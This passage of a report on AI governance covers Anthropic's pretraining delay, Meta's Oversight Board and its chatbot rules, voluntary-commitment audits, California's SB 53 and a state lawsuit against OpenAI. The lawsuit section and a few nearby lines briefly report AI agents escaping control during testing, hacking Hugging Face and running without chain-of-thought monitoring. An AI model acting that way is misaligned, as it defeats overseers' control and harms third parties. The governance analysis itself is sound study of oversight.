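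In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data. Anthropic wanted the time to protect the model better against theft and to improve its alignment.

Separately, Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models after finding that its misuse classifiers, programs that detect dangerous requests and answers, were not good enough for more capable models. The pause delayed some launches. It was to last until the classifiers improved, and Amodei set no six-week limit on it. Anthropic had also limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

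Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of a rival, the delay would use up half its lead. He said no safety or security incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if not satisfied with its progress by January.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much work stopped. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one reader suspected that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and planned to use the time and computing power for later stages of training. Another replied that if the pause were a cover for racing ahead, somebody inside the company would probably expose it. The first reader's suspicion is plausible, because pretraining happens in separate large runs with natural gaps between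 them. An outsider would need Anthropic's original schedule and its records of computer use to check it.

Other steps make it less likely that the delay was purely cosmetic. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic was moving more than 100 employees to safety and security work, including several of the most senior leaders of its work on more capable models. It had already moved dozens of technical staff in the preceding months. Anthropic also planned to try waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research to improve future models. Amodei wanted a law requiring a much longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days.

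Amodei's explanation of the pretraining delay begins "We recently decided" and mentions neither the board nor the trust. The February policy assigned decisions about development and deployment to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, so management probably made this one. The trustees may have encouraged it privately. But with no known disagreement, the delay is evidence of Amodei's priorities rather than of any body's authority over him. The people who chose the delay can end it in January if they decide the safeguards are good enough.

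Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent that day to close at $106.45. The gain of $14.57 a share added about $3.5 billion to the value of each founder's roughly 240 million shares. Investors may have thought that avoiding an accident was well worth a six-week delay, or taken the delay as a sign that the next model would be very powerful. Other news could also have contributed. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) noted rumours from the weekend before that Anthropic had used AI to make a breakthrough in defeating encryption, which the company had not confirmed.

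If investors reward caution, firms have less reason to skip review than in the two-firm example. But one day's trading is weak evidence that the reward would last. Shareholders and Amodei would face a harder test if a delay let OpenAI take many of Anthropic's customers.

Many of Anthropic's critics wanted more than a delay. On the day its shares began trading, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters to demand a ban on using AI to build ever more capable AI. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Amodei still considered it "infeasible and undesirable" to stop or pause AI development altogether, though he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

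In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objected to Amodei's idea of a "race to the top", in which Anthropic stays at the frontier and its good practices spread to competitors. He argued that Anthropic's standards are still far too low, and that by racing it also encourages others to build superintelligence sooner. He accepted that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests, but said that at other times it doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes force its decisions.

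## Meta: binding rulings on posts, internal approval for chatbots

Anthropic's managers can end the delays they chose, but Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has promised to obey its Oversight Board's rulings on whether a post must come down or go back up, even when it disagrees. This was the only example of such binding powers that Schuett and colleagues could name in 2023, and it covers only posts. Meta's own staff approved the rules for its chatbots, and those rules allowed romantic roleplay with children.

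### A court for posts

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, suggested in April 2018 that Facebook might need "some sort of structure, almost like a Supreme Court", according to the legal affairs site Lawfare. The company, then called Facebook, set out its plan for an oversight board in *Establishing Structure and Governance for an Independent Oversight Board* (2019), and the board began hearing appeals in 2020.

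Meta pays for the board through a separate trust. It put in $130 million in 2019 and another $150 million in 2022, according to Axios' *Meta provides another $150 million in funding for its Oversight Board* (2022). The trust is irrevocable, so Meta can't take the money back after a ruling it dislikes.

The Oversight Board's charter (2023) also protects board members. Meta appoints the trustees, who must be independent and can remove a member for breaking the code of conduct but not for a decision about content. Members serve up to three three-year terms. Meta helped choose the first members, and a committee of the board has selected candidates since then. The board has a full-time staff, which OpenAI's safety committee apparently lacks.

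Suppose Meta deletes a post that quotes a politician's slur to criticise it. If the user loses an appeal within Meta, she can ask the board to take the case. If it does, a panel examines whether the deletion fitted Meta's policies and values, paying particular attention to human rights norms on free expression. If the panel orders Meta to restore the post, Meta must do so promptly unless that could break the law. Meta must also assess whether it can feasibly restore identical posts in a similar context.

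The panel might also recommend that Meta write a clearer exception for people who quote slurs. Meta can refuse, but it has to consider the recommendation and say publicly what it did in response, much as Merck's managers must explain themselves to their ethics panel.

Changing the Oversight Board's charter requires the agreement of Meta, a majority of the trustees and a majority of the board. Meta therefore can't narrow the board's powers alone, nor can the board widen them without Meta. By contrast, Anthropic's directors only have to consult the company's trust before rewriting its safety policy.

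A critique in a Harvard law journal, *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*, objects that the board's rulings "technically bind no one" and that it exists "at the whim of its creator". The first objection is legal because no state gave the board its mandate. The second has become more pressing because Meta decides whether to keep funding the board. In 2024 Meta committed at least $30 million a year for three years, according to Quartz (2026). By April 2026 it had paid only half of a smaller sum for 2028 while it discussed the board's future, according to Engadget's *Meta isn't setting its Oversight Board free just yet*.

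In May the board's co-chair, Paolo Carozza, announced in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* that Meta had secured the board's operations through 2028. Meta had considered abandoning the project before it provided $13 million in new money, according to a Reuters report cited by Social Media Today. The new money is less than half the minimum for one year under the 2024 commitment, though it came on top of earlier funds. An irrevocable trust protects the money Meta has already paid in, but members still depend on Meta for future payments.

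### What 200 rulings show

Two board members, Yoshino and Lemos (2026), write in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* that the board had issued more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations by July 2026. By the board's own count, Meta has adopted about 75 percent of the recommendations in whole or in part. Yoshino and Lemos write that the decisions bound Meta, but they don't report how many Meta carried out.

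The 75 percent figure is hard to interpret because it combines recommendations that Meta adopted in full with those it adopted only in part. At least some of the advice mattered. Engadget reported that Meta began labelling AI content under new rules after the board criticised the company's rules on manipulated media.

Critics have long said the board is too slow. It has decided about three cases a month, out of millions of requests, and a decision can take months. A few well-chosen rulings could guide many later decisions if Meta's moderators applied them widely, but the charter requires this only for identical posts, and only where feasible.

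The rulings carry real operational authority, since Meta has to reverse decisions it had made and defended. However, Meta gives up almost nothing by restoring or deleting a single post, so it has little reason to break its promise to comply. Its compliance is therefore weak evidence of what it would do if an outside board told it to hold back a product.

### The policy change of January 2025

In January 2025 Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end fact-checking in the United States and roll back hate speech rules that protected immigrants and LGBTQ users. Meta would also remove many kinds of rule-breaking posts only after a user reported them, according to Engadget's *The Oversight Board will weigh in on Meta’s new hate speech policies*. Meta had sometimes asked the Oversight Board for advice on major policy changes, but didn't consult it about these. Zuckerberg reportedly led the changes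 after meeting Donald Trump, then president-elect.

Meta did not violate the charter by leaving the board out. The board judges individual decisions against content policies that Meta writes. Zuckerberg had once said that Facebook should not make so many important decisions about speech and safety on its own, and critics now asked what the board was for.

The board continued to rule on cases. It later complained that Meta had announced the changes "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure", as quoted in The A.V. Club's *Meta's Oversight Board sounds pretty blindsided by Zuckerberg's fact-check ending decree*. It let Meta leave up posts about transgender people's access to bathrooms but ordered it to remove posts with racist slurs. It also made 17 recommendations, according to The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet. Meta welcomed the rulings that left posts up and didn't comment on those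 that required it to take posts down.

The board kept its power over posts and used it against the direction Zuckerberg had chosen, but it could not restore the old policy. Meta was under no pressure from a competitor's launch, and as at Axon, a determined chief executive was enough to bypass the outside experts.

A similar dispute continued in 2026 over Community Notes, a system in which users add context to misleading posts. The board had advised Meta to test the system carefully before expanding it, and Meta began with tests in 16 Latin American countries. In a September statement, the Oversight Board (2026) credited Meta with testing first, but it was still waiting for a report it had requested on how Meta would judge the risks in each country. It also urged Meta not to treat the notes as a replacement for fact-checking. Meta wanted the notes to become its standard way of adding context,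 according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026). Meta seems to have accepted the advice about testing more readily than the advice about keeping fact-checking.

### AI posts but not AI products

The Oversight Board's binding power extends to posts that people make with AI. In *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*, the board overruled Meta and ordered the company to remove a fake video of a local politician because the video contained hate speech against refugees. In September 2026 the board called Meta's rules on such fakes "consistently and fundamentally inadequate" and asked the company to prioritize AI content that users report (Bell, 2026, *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes are 'consistently and fundamentally inadequate'*).

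But the board can't stop Meta from releasing the AI model that makes such a video. Its charter limits it to the powers listed there, which don't include approving products or models. A spokesperson for the board told Engadget in the spring of 2026 that its mandate was unchanged. In a July report on AI, the Oversight Board (2026) still described its powers as binding decisions on individual content and recommendations on policy.

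Chatbot conversations don't fit the appeals process well either. Only someone who posted the content or reported it to Meta can appeal to the board, and a chatbot's private answer to one user is not a post. Meta could perhaps have asked the board for an opinion on its chatbot rules, but the charter makes all such opinions advisory.

The board also has no veto over Meta's use of AI to moderate posts, even though content moderation is its field of expertise. It has only been able to comment. Meta plans to rely more on AI systems and less on human moderators. In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, the board's leaders welcomed the possible benefits, such as fewer wrongful deletions, and asked for transparency and independent oversight.

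The Oversight Board planned to start reviewing penalties against whole accounts in 2026, according to Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board wants to expand its powers in 2026* (2025). In July it published a study of ten AI models, including Meta's, and warned that they might be restricting free expression. *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* (Bell, 2026) described the study as part of the board's attempt to gain influence beyond Meta.

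In autumn 2025 the board began asking Meta to let it work with other AI companies, which would require changes to its legal documents. Meta had not agreed by the following April. According to Engadget's anonymous source, some AI companies had privately expressed interest. But board members have spent years learning confidential details of how Meta moderates content, and Meta now competes with those companies. Meta had once promoted the idea that the board could work with other social media platforms, so competition in AI may have made it less willing to share the board.

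### Who approved the chatbot rules

In August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal Meta document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". The document was more than 200 pages long and set out which behaviour staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training Meta's chatbots, according to Dawn's *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids*, a copy of the Reuters report. The rules allowed chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children, give false medical information, and help users argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people.

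According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the rules. The rules set some limits, such as barring chatbots from describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Somebody had evidently thought about where to draw the line, which makes it harder to dismiss the passages on children as an oversight.

Meta confirmed that the document was authentic. After Reuters asked about it, Meta removed the passages that permitted flirting and romantic roleplay with children, Global News reported. Meta said the passages conflicted with its policies. If so, its lawyers, policy staff and chief ethicist had approved rules that violated those policies.

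Later that month Meta said it was training its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations and discussions of suicide and self-harm with teenagers. In January 2026 it said it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters while it worked on a new version. The internal approval process had not led to the earlier, narrower changes, which Meta made within days of reporters' questions, and the wider changes came only after the public outcry.

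The published accounts don't include the chief ethicist's view of the disputed passages. The ethicist may have agreed with them, objected and lost, or approved a very long document without studying every example, which is much how an overloaded superior loses real control in Aghion and Tirole's model. The ethicist may also have made an earlier draft less harmful. In any of these cases, having the ethicist's name on the document didn't guarantee that the rules would protect children.

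Commercial pressure may have influenced the rules, because a chatbot that flirts probably keeps some users talking for longer. Reuters reported that Zuckerberg had pushed for more engaging chatbots after cautious versions seemed "boring", according to *Meta backtracks on rules letting chatbots be creepy to kids*. Meta would not comment on his role in the rules, and the report doesn't show that the people who approved them were responding to him.

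An ethics sign-off can therefore do harm if it makes other employees less likely to question a rule. A contractor uncomfortable with the example conversations would have seen that legal, policy and ethics staff had all accepted them. Evidence that the chief ethicist had ever refused to approve something would be a much better indication of the role's authority than this approval is.

Meta had fewer people dedicated to raising such questions by then. In November 2023 The Information reported that the company had broken up its Responsible AI team, moving most members to generative AI products and others to AI infrastructure. Meta said it would continue to support responsible development. Microsoft had similarly reassigned most of its ethics team the year before. Nobody has shown that Meta's Responsible AI team would have seen the chatbot rules or been able to change them.

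### Would this kind of board work for AI developers?

In *Tying Tech to the Mast* (2026), Oversight Board member Suzanne Nossel draws on the board's experience to assess what AI companies need. The title alludes to Odysseus, who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering toward them. Meta similarly bound itself in advance on individual posts, but it remained free to change its policies and release its products.

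Earlier in 2026, in *Claude's Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*, Nossel criticised the "constitution" that Anthropic had written to guide Claude's behaviour. She called the 80-page document "heartening, earnest and deeply alarming" and wrote that it was about "vibes, not rights". According to Yoshino and Lemos's summary, she argued that it had no enforcement mechanism and did not recognise users' rights. A company that both writes and interprets such a document can always decide that it has complied.

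Yoshino and Lemos want AI companies to set up independent bodies with some binding powers, irrevocable funding and members the company can't remove for unwelcome decisions. These bodies would publish their reasoning and judge the company by standards it can't change for convenience, such as human rights law. Yoshino and Lemos criticise Anthropic's trust for its secrecy, its one-year terms and shareholders' power to override it. The point about shareholders may be out of date after Anthropic's share sale, but publishing the trust's decisions would help outsiders judge whether the trustees ever influence a release.

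These writers have an interest in the board's reputation, and a new role in AI could bring it money from companies other than Meta. Nossel told Engadget that she was not directly pitching the board to Anthropic, but said its members were "very interested" in what their experience could offer. In October the board addressed AI developers in an open letter, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026). Some people outside the board agree with its members, including a former OpenAI researcher who cited it as an example of the independent governance that AI companies need.

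The board's small caseload would be less of a problem at an AI developer, which releases far fewer major models than Meta removes posts. The timing of its rulings would be a bigger problem, because Meta can restore a wrongly deleted post months later, but a company can't undo a cyberattack that a released model has already helped someone carry out. The charter allows faster rulings in urgent cases, but Meta has to request them. If an AI developer copied that rule, managers in a hurry to launch could choose not to ask. For the board's veto to matter, releases would have to wait for its decision.

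## Whether published commitments bind: outside audits and California's law

Most AI developers have no outside board with binding powers, but the large ones have published many promises about safety. Researchers and campaigners have scored how well companies keep them, and since January 2026 a California law has made some of the promises enforceable.

### Scoring companies on their promises

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. These included testing their models for dangerous abilities, guarding them against theft and empowering their trust and safety teams. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The White House did not set up a system to check whether the companies kept their commitments.

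Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items and scored all 16 companies on what each had made public by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every item independently and agreed in 76 percent of cases. The whole team discussed the rest. Much of the disagreement came from the commitments' vague wording.

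The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI did best with 83 percent and Apple worst with 13, though Apple had signed only five months before the cutoff. The commitment to make AI-generated sound and images traceable scored highest, at 92 percent. That score is inflated because half the companies made no models that generate sound or images and got the points automatically. The other companies averaged 84 percent.

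Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need in order to copy it. Eleven of the 16 scored zero. The paper gives the average as 17 percent in one place and 22.9 percent in another, but the higher figure can't be right, given the 11 zeros and no score above 66.7 percent. Some companies may have good security that they prefer not to describe. Every company reported what its models could do, which also advertises them, but none got credit for helping citizens understand the technology.

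One item, which comes close to measuring authority, gave a company credit for empowering its trust and safety team if it named such a team and documented that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection, a chatbot maker, met this standard. Google did so partly by building safety assessments into its launch process. But Google's reviewers had also assessed Bard before its launch, and they had no power to stop it.

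Wang and colleagues also gave companies credit for good steps even when other conduct contradicted them. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations. The paper came out in August 2025, the same month Reuters revealed Meta's chatbot rules on children.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more recent conduct. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3, 2026, and seven outside experts used it to grade them. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, Meta got a D+, and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D−. Elon Musk's xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral failed.

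According to the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold. The institute found it unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a release independently of the executives. It urged OpenAI to stop letting its leaders override the Safety Advisory Group, and found no procedure at xAI linking a breached threshold to a release decision. These comments are more useful for judging authority than the letter grades, which average 37 indicators ranging from watermarks to military contracts.

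The grades also reflect the graders' views. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) pointed out that the institute has long called for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several panel members share its concerns. Mistral, which had not answered the institute's survey, told Axios that the index penalises companies that publish their models' weights and let customers add their own safeguards.

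Both audits depend heavily on what companies choose to disclose. The Future of Life Institute also used news reports, but it acknowledges that it can't verify individual company claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. A company could therefore score well for describing a committee that has never refused anything, or badly because it didn't disclose a strong one. An auditor would need the records of a release decision to learn who made it.

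### A law that lets companies write the rules

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. The largest developers must publish a safety framework for catastrophic risks, which the law defines as incidents that could kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. They must follow the framework and may not mislead the public about whether they do. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

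California's AI safety law only requires companies to follow the rules they set for themselves, according to Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies. "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," he said in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). A company's framework has to describe its internal governance practices, but the law doesn't require anyone inside the company to have a veto, so a framework that left every release to the chief executive could comply.

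The case for this approach is that companies understand their models much better than legislators do. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) say the law lets companies design their own precautions but gives government bodies the power to check their claims. They expect the evidence the law produces to help legislators write better laws later. One of the report's writers was Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the former Anthropic trustee who has since taken a senior job at the company.

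Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier California bill, SB 1047, that would have gone further than SB 53. SB 1047 originally included third-party audits, which SB 53 lacks, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*. Legislators also weakened SB 53 after the technology industry lobbied against it, Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, predicted that audits might return under California's next governor.

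SB 53's whistleblower protections may help safety staff more than its fines do. Before the law passed, a reviewer who saw a company break its own framework could complain to a manager or go to a journalist. Now the breach may be illegal, and the reviewer has some protection when reporting it. This gives her a stronger argument in a dispute about a launch if the framework includes a definite commitment on the problem she has found.

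### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI gave the law its first public test within weeks. In early February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, while trying to regain its lead in AI coding. Sam Altman said it was the first model to reach the High level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

The Midas Project read the framework as requiring safeguards at that level to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. It accused OpenAI of releasing the model without them and therefore breaking SB 53. Nolan (2026) set out both sides of the argument in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

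OpenAI replied that the framework required these safeguards only if a model combined High cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work by itself over extended periods. It believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy and concluded that the safeguards weren't necessary. OpenAI acknowledged that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the safety report it published with the model.

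This defence has two weak points. OpenAI explained the wording only when it released the model, so anyone relying on the framework beforehand could reasonably have expected the safeguards. Nathan Calvin of Encode said the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. OpenAI also had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests and the judgment of its own experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project countered that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

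None of this proves that OpenAI broke the law. If its reading of the framework was reasonable and the model lacked autonomy, OpenAI followed its own rules. But the company wrote the rule, interpreted it, and judged whether the facts met it, all near the time of a launch it wanted. The Safety Advisory Group appears in this dispute as support for OpenAI's decision. It may have examined the evidence carefully and agreed, but nothing public shows whether it could have delayed the model's release if it had disagreed.

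The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but could not confirm or deny an investigation. By early December there was no public sign that the state had penalised OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex.

### Do enforceable promises become narrower?

In May 2026, three months after the complaint, OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework. It wrote this one to comply with SB 53 and with the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. Not For Private Gain, the coalition that reviewed OpenAI's restructuring promises, called it a "watered-down version" of the Preparedness Framework. The two differ in several ways:

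| Subject | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| A model reaches the Critical level | OpenAI stops further development | No such commitment |
| Outside testers | OpenAI works with them on evaluations and on testing safeguards | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
| Safety Advisory Group | Judges whether models cross thresholds and whether safeguards are good enough | No such responsibility |
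| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covered | Mostly not covered |
| Kinds of risk | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI research | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; loss of control |

The first four rows, which follow Not For Private Gain's comparison, support the critics. The missing commitments are also the ones that could set OpenAI back the most in a race, such as stopping development or accepting an outsider's findings. The gap on internal models is especially serious because the attack on Hugging Face came mainly from an internal model.

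In the last row, by contrast, the newer framework adds manipulation and loss of control, which the older one doesn't treat as separate categories. Its four categories match those in the European code, so regulators seem to have widened the list of risks OpenAI has to consider, while OpenAI limited what it promised to do about them.

SB 53 gives companies a reason to behave like this. In the two-firm example, a fine stops both firms from skipping review because it applies to both. Under SB 53, a firm that has promised a review can be fined for skipping it, but a rival that wrote in its framework only that it "may consider" a review can skip it without being fined. The law does require every framework to address certain subjects, so a company can't promise nothing. But more precise and demanding promises give it more ways to break the law.

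The law does not explain every weakened promise. In February 2026, Anthropic gave up its general promise to pause, mainly because of what its rivals might do, and the Future of Life Institute found that other companies had also made their pledges depend on competitors. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework remained in force alongside the newer document it wrote for regulators, and OpenAI was acting under the Framework when it paused some of its work on Astra in August. The Framework may therefore have restrained OpenAI more than the newer document did, even though it is less enforceable.

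OpenAI may not have followed the newer framework either. The framework commits OpenAI to assigning each new model a risk tier from one to three in each of the four categories. Forlini reported in September that OpenAI had published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year.

OpenAI told Forlini that it was confident it had complied. It called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation of our approach" and said the newer document explained how its practices fitted particular legal requirements. OpenAI had rated the models under the older Preparedness Framework, and had rated Astra Critical for hacking. But those ratings don't address the complaint about loss of control, because the older framework doesn't assess it. OpenAI had promised to rate that kind of danger, which its models demonstrated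 in July, but apparently had not published a rating.

This complaint is simpler than the one about GPT-5.3-Codex because anyone can check whether a published safety report contains a tier. OpenAI could have added four numbers to each report without delaying a launch, so the omission looks more like carelessness, or a different reading of the rule, than a concession to competitive pressure.

### What a fine would cost

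A $1 million fine is tiny for a leading developer. Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). That is about $1 million every eight minutes.

A fine deters a company only if it exceeds what the company gains by breaking the rule. Suppose a company of Anthropic's size skipped a safeguard to launch a week earlier, and this raised its revenue for the week by 1 percent. The company would gain about $13 million, 13 times the maximum fine for one violation. If it also thought it had only a one in ten chance of being caught, its expected fine would be $100,000.

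The total could be higher if the state counted many violations. Nolan wrote that penalties might reach millions of dollars, depending on how serious a breach was and how long it lasted. Bad publicity could hurt OpenAI much more, because the company hopes to sell shares to the public and a court ruling that it had broken its own safety rules could frighten investors and customers. The fine alone would hardly affect a decision about a major launch, but a reviewer inside the company might persuade a cautious lawyer to delay a release by warning of a lawsuit.

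### The lawsuit over Hugging Face

In November, California took OpenAI to court over the attack on Hugging Face. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 had not covered the attack. Wiener called that gap a mistake. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the company asked the state in August to strengthen the law.

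Attorney General Rob Bonta filed the suit in San Francisco on November 16, according to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026). His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws in its heading. Both laws are much older than SB 53 and apply to ordinary businesses.

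Announcing the case in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office accused OpenAI of knowingly developing and testing models without adequate safeguards. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, but failed to follow its own internal policies. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing, and that the company answered subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages.

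No court has yet ruled on these claims. OpenAI has conceded that its programs for monitoring a model's chain of thought "did not run on the evaluations in this incident", as Not For Private Gain quotes the company. That concession may help the state, but OpenAI could reply that it never promised to run those programs on every test. The outcome may therefore depend on exactly what it told the public.

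The suit could change OpenAI's conduct more than a fine under SB 53 would. The state wants an injunction, which could require OpenAI to test its models differently and face further penalties if it disobeyed. A stated commitment can have legal force even if no AI law mentions it, because a business that misleads the public about its safety practices may break ordinary consumer law. But that protection came only after the attack, so it would not have helped an employee trying to stop the tests in June.

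Bonta sued both OpenAI's company and its nonprofit. A year earlier he had agreed to OpenAI's restructuring on the condition that a committee of the nonprofit would oversee safety. The state hasn't shown what the committee knew, but that may come out in the suit, since the court could order OpenAI to hand over internal records it has refused to publish.

### New York, Illinois and Washington

SB 53 has served as a model for laws in New York and Illinois. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* groups all three as laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The maximum fine is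 $1 million for a first violation, as in California, and $3 million for later ones, which is still small relative to a leading developer's revenue.

Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor with access to internal records could find out things that public scorecards can't show, such as whether a safety group saw the final test results before a launch, what it recommended, and whether the chief executive overruled it.

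The value of such an audit depends on the framework the auditor is checking. If a framework says that OpenAI "may" consult outside experts and OpenAI consults nobody, the auditor has no breach to report. Audits could also make companies more cautious about what they promise. Leading companies release major models within weeks of one another, so many more will probably come out before 2028.

The federal government has already shown that it can act faster. According to the Future of Life Institute, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model within days of its public release in June 2026, citing national security under export-control rules. The department didn't need any of the state laws to do this, and it used a power that most safety bodies lack. However, export-control orders deal with national security, so officials can't be relied on to use them when a chatbot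 harms its users or a company ignores its own framework.

### Ethics committees required by law in China

China goes further than the American states by requiring some organisations to have an ethics committee that can refuse a project. Under its *Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Review (Trial)*, in force since December 2023, companies working on AI must set up such a committee if their research involves ethically sensitive areas. The committee must have at least seven members, including some from outside the organisation.

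A project covered by the rules can't begin without the committee's approval, and the committee can later suspend or end it. A few kinds of AI need a second review by outside experts. These include algorithms that can mobilise public opinion and highly autonomous systems that make decisions where people's safety or health is at risk.

This is a real veto on paper, and it applies before research starts, when stopping is much easier than it is just before a launch. Otherwise, the committees resemble internal boards elsewhere. The organisation appoints the members, most of whom may be its own employees, and has considerable influence over whether a project counts as sensitive. A company developing a general-purpose model might reasonably claim that the research isn't sensitive, even if some later uses are.

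No leading Chinese developer is publicly known to have given up a model because its ethics committee refused to approve it. Committees may have rejected projects privately or persuaded researchers to change them before a vote, but little information is public. The Future of Life Institute found no published safety framework and no clear governance structure at Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or DeepSeek, and attributed their grades largely to Chinese regulation rather than to the companies' own leadership. It described deferring entirely to the government as a form of "complete passivity".

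### Proposals before Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, but none had become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to the newsletter Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). They would also leave stronger state laws in place.

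Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable to third parties for what their models do unintentionally. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. The revised version of Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. In September, OpenAI supported an earlier version that would have required leading companies to let outside evaluators into their development process, as Rubio-Licht (2026) reported in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*.

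Under SB 53, a company may launch unless its own framework prohibits it, and the state can only seek a penalty afterwards. Schiff's bill would require government approval before a launch. This would give a company's safety staff bargaining power, because management would need their evidence to get the approval. Every American competitor would also face the same delay, which would remove much of the disadvantage of being careful alone.

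Dario Amodei has asked for some of the same things. In November he proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. He also wants evaluators inside companies, with what he described in September as "employee-like access", to check whether companies keep their safety commitments. An evaluator with that access could see a rejected warning or a rewritten risk report within days. The rules would apply to Amodei's own company and its rivals. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The phrase reflects a worry that large companies may favour rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow.

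AI companies that call for restraint tend to attach conditions. The Future of Life Institute observed in July that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind's chief executive had all endorsed some option to slow or pause development, but only if companies in several countries stopped at the same time under verifiable rules. None had promised to go first. Anthropic's training delay in November was a partial exception, because the company did not wait for others to act.

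### A standards body run by the companies

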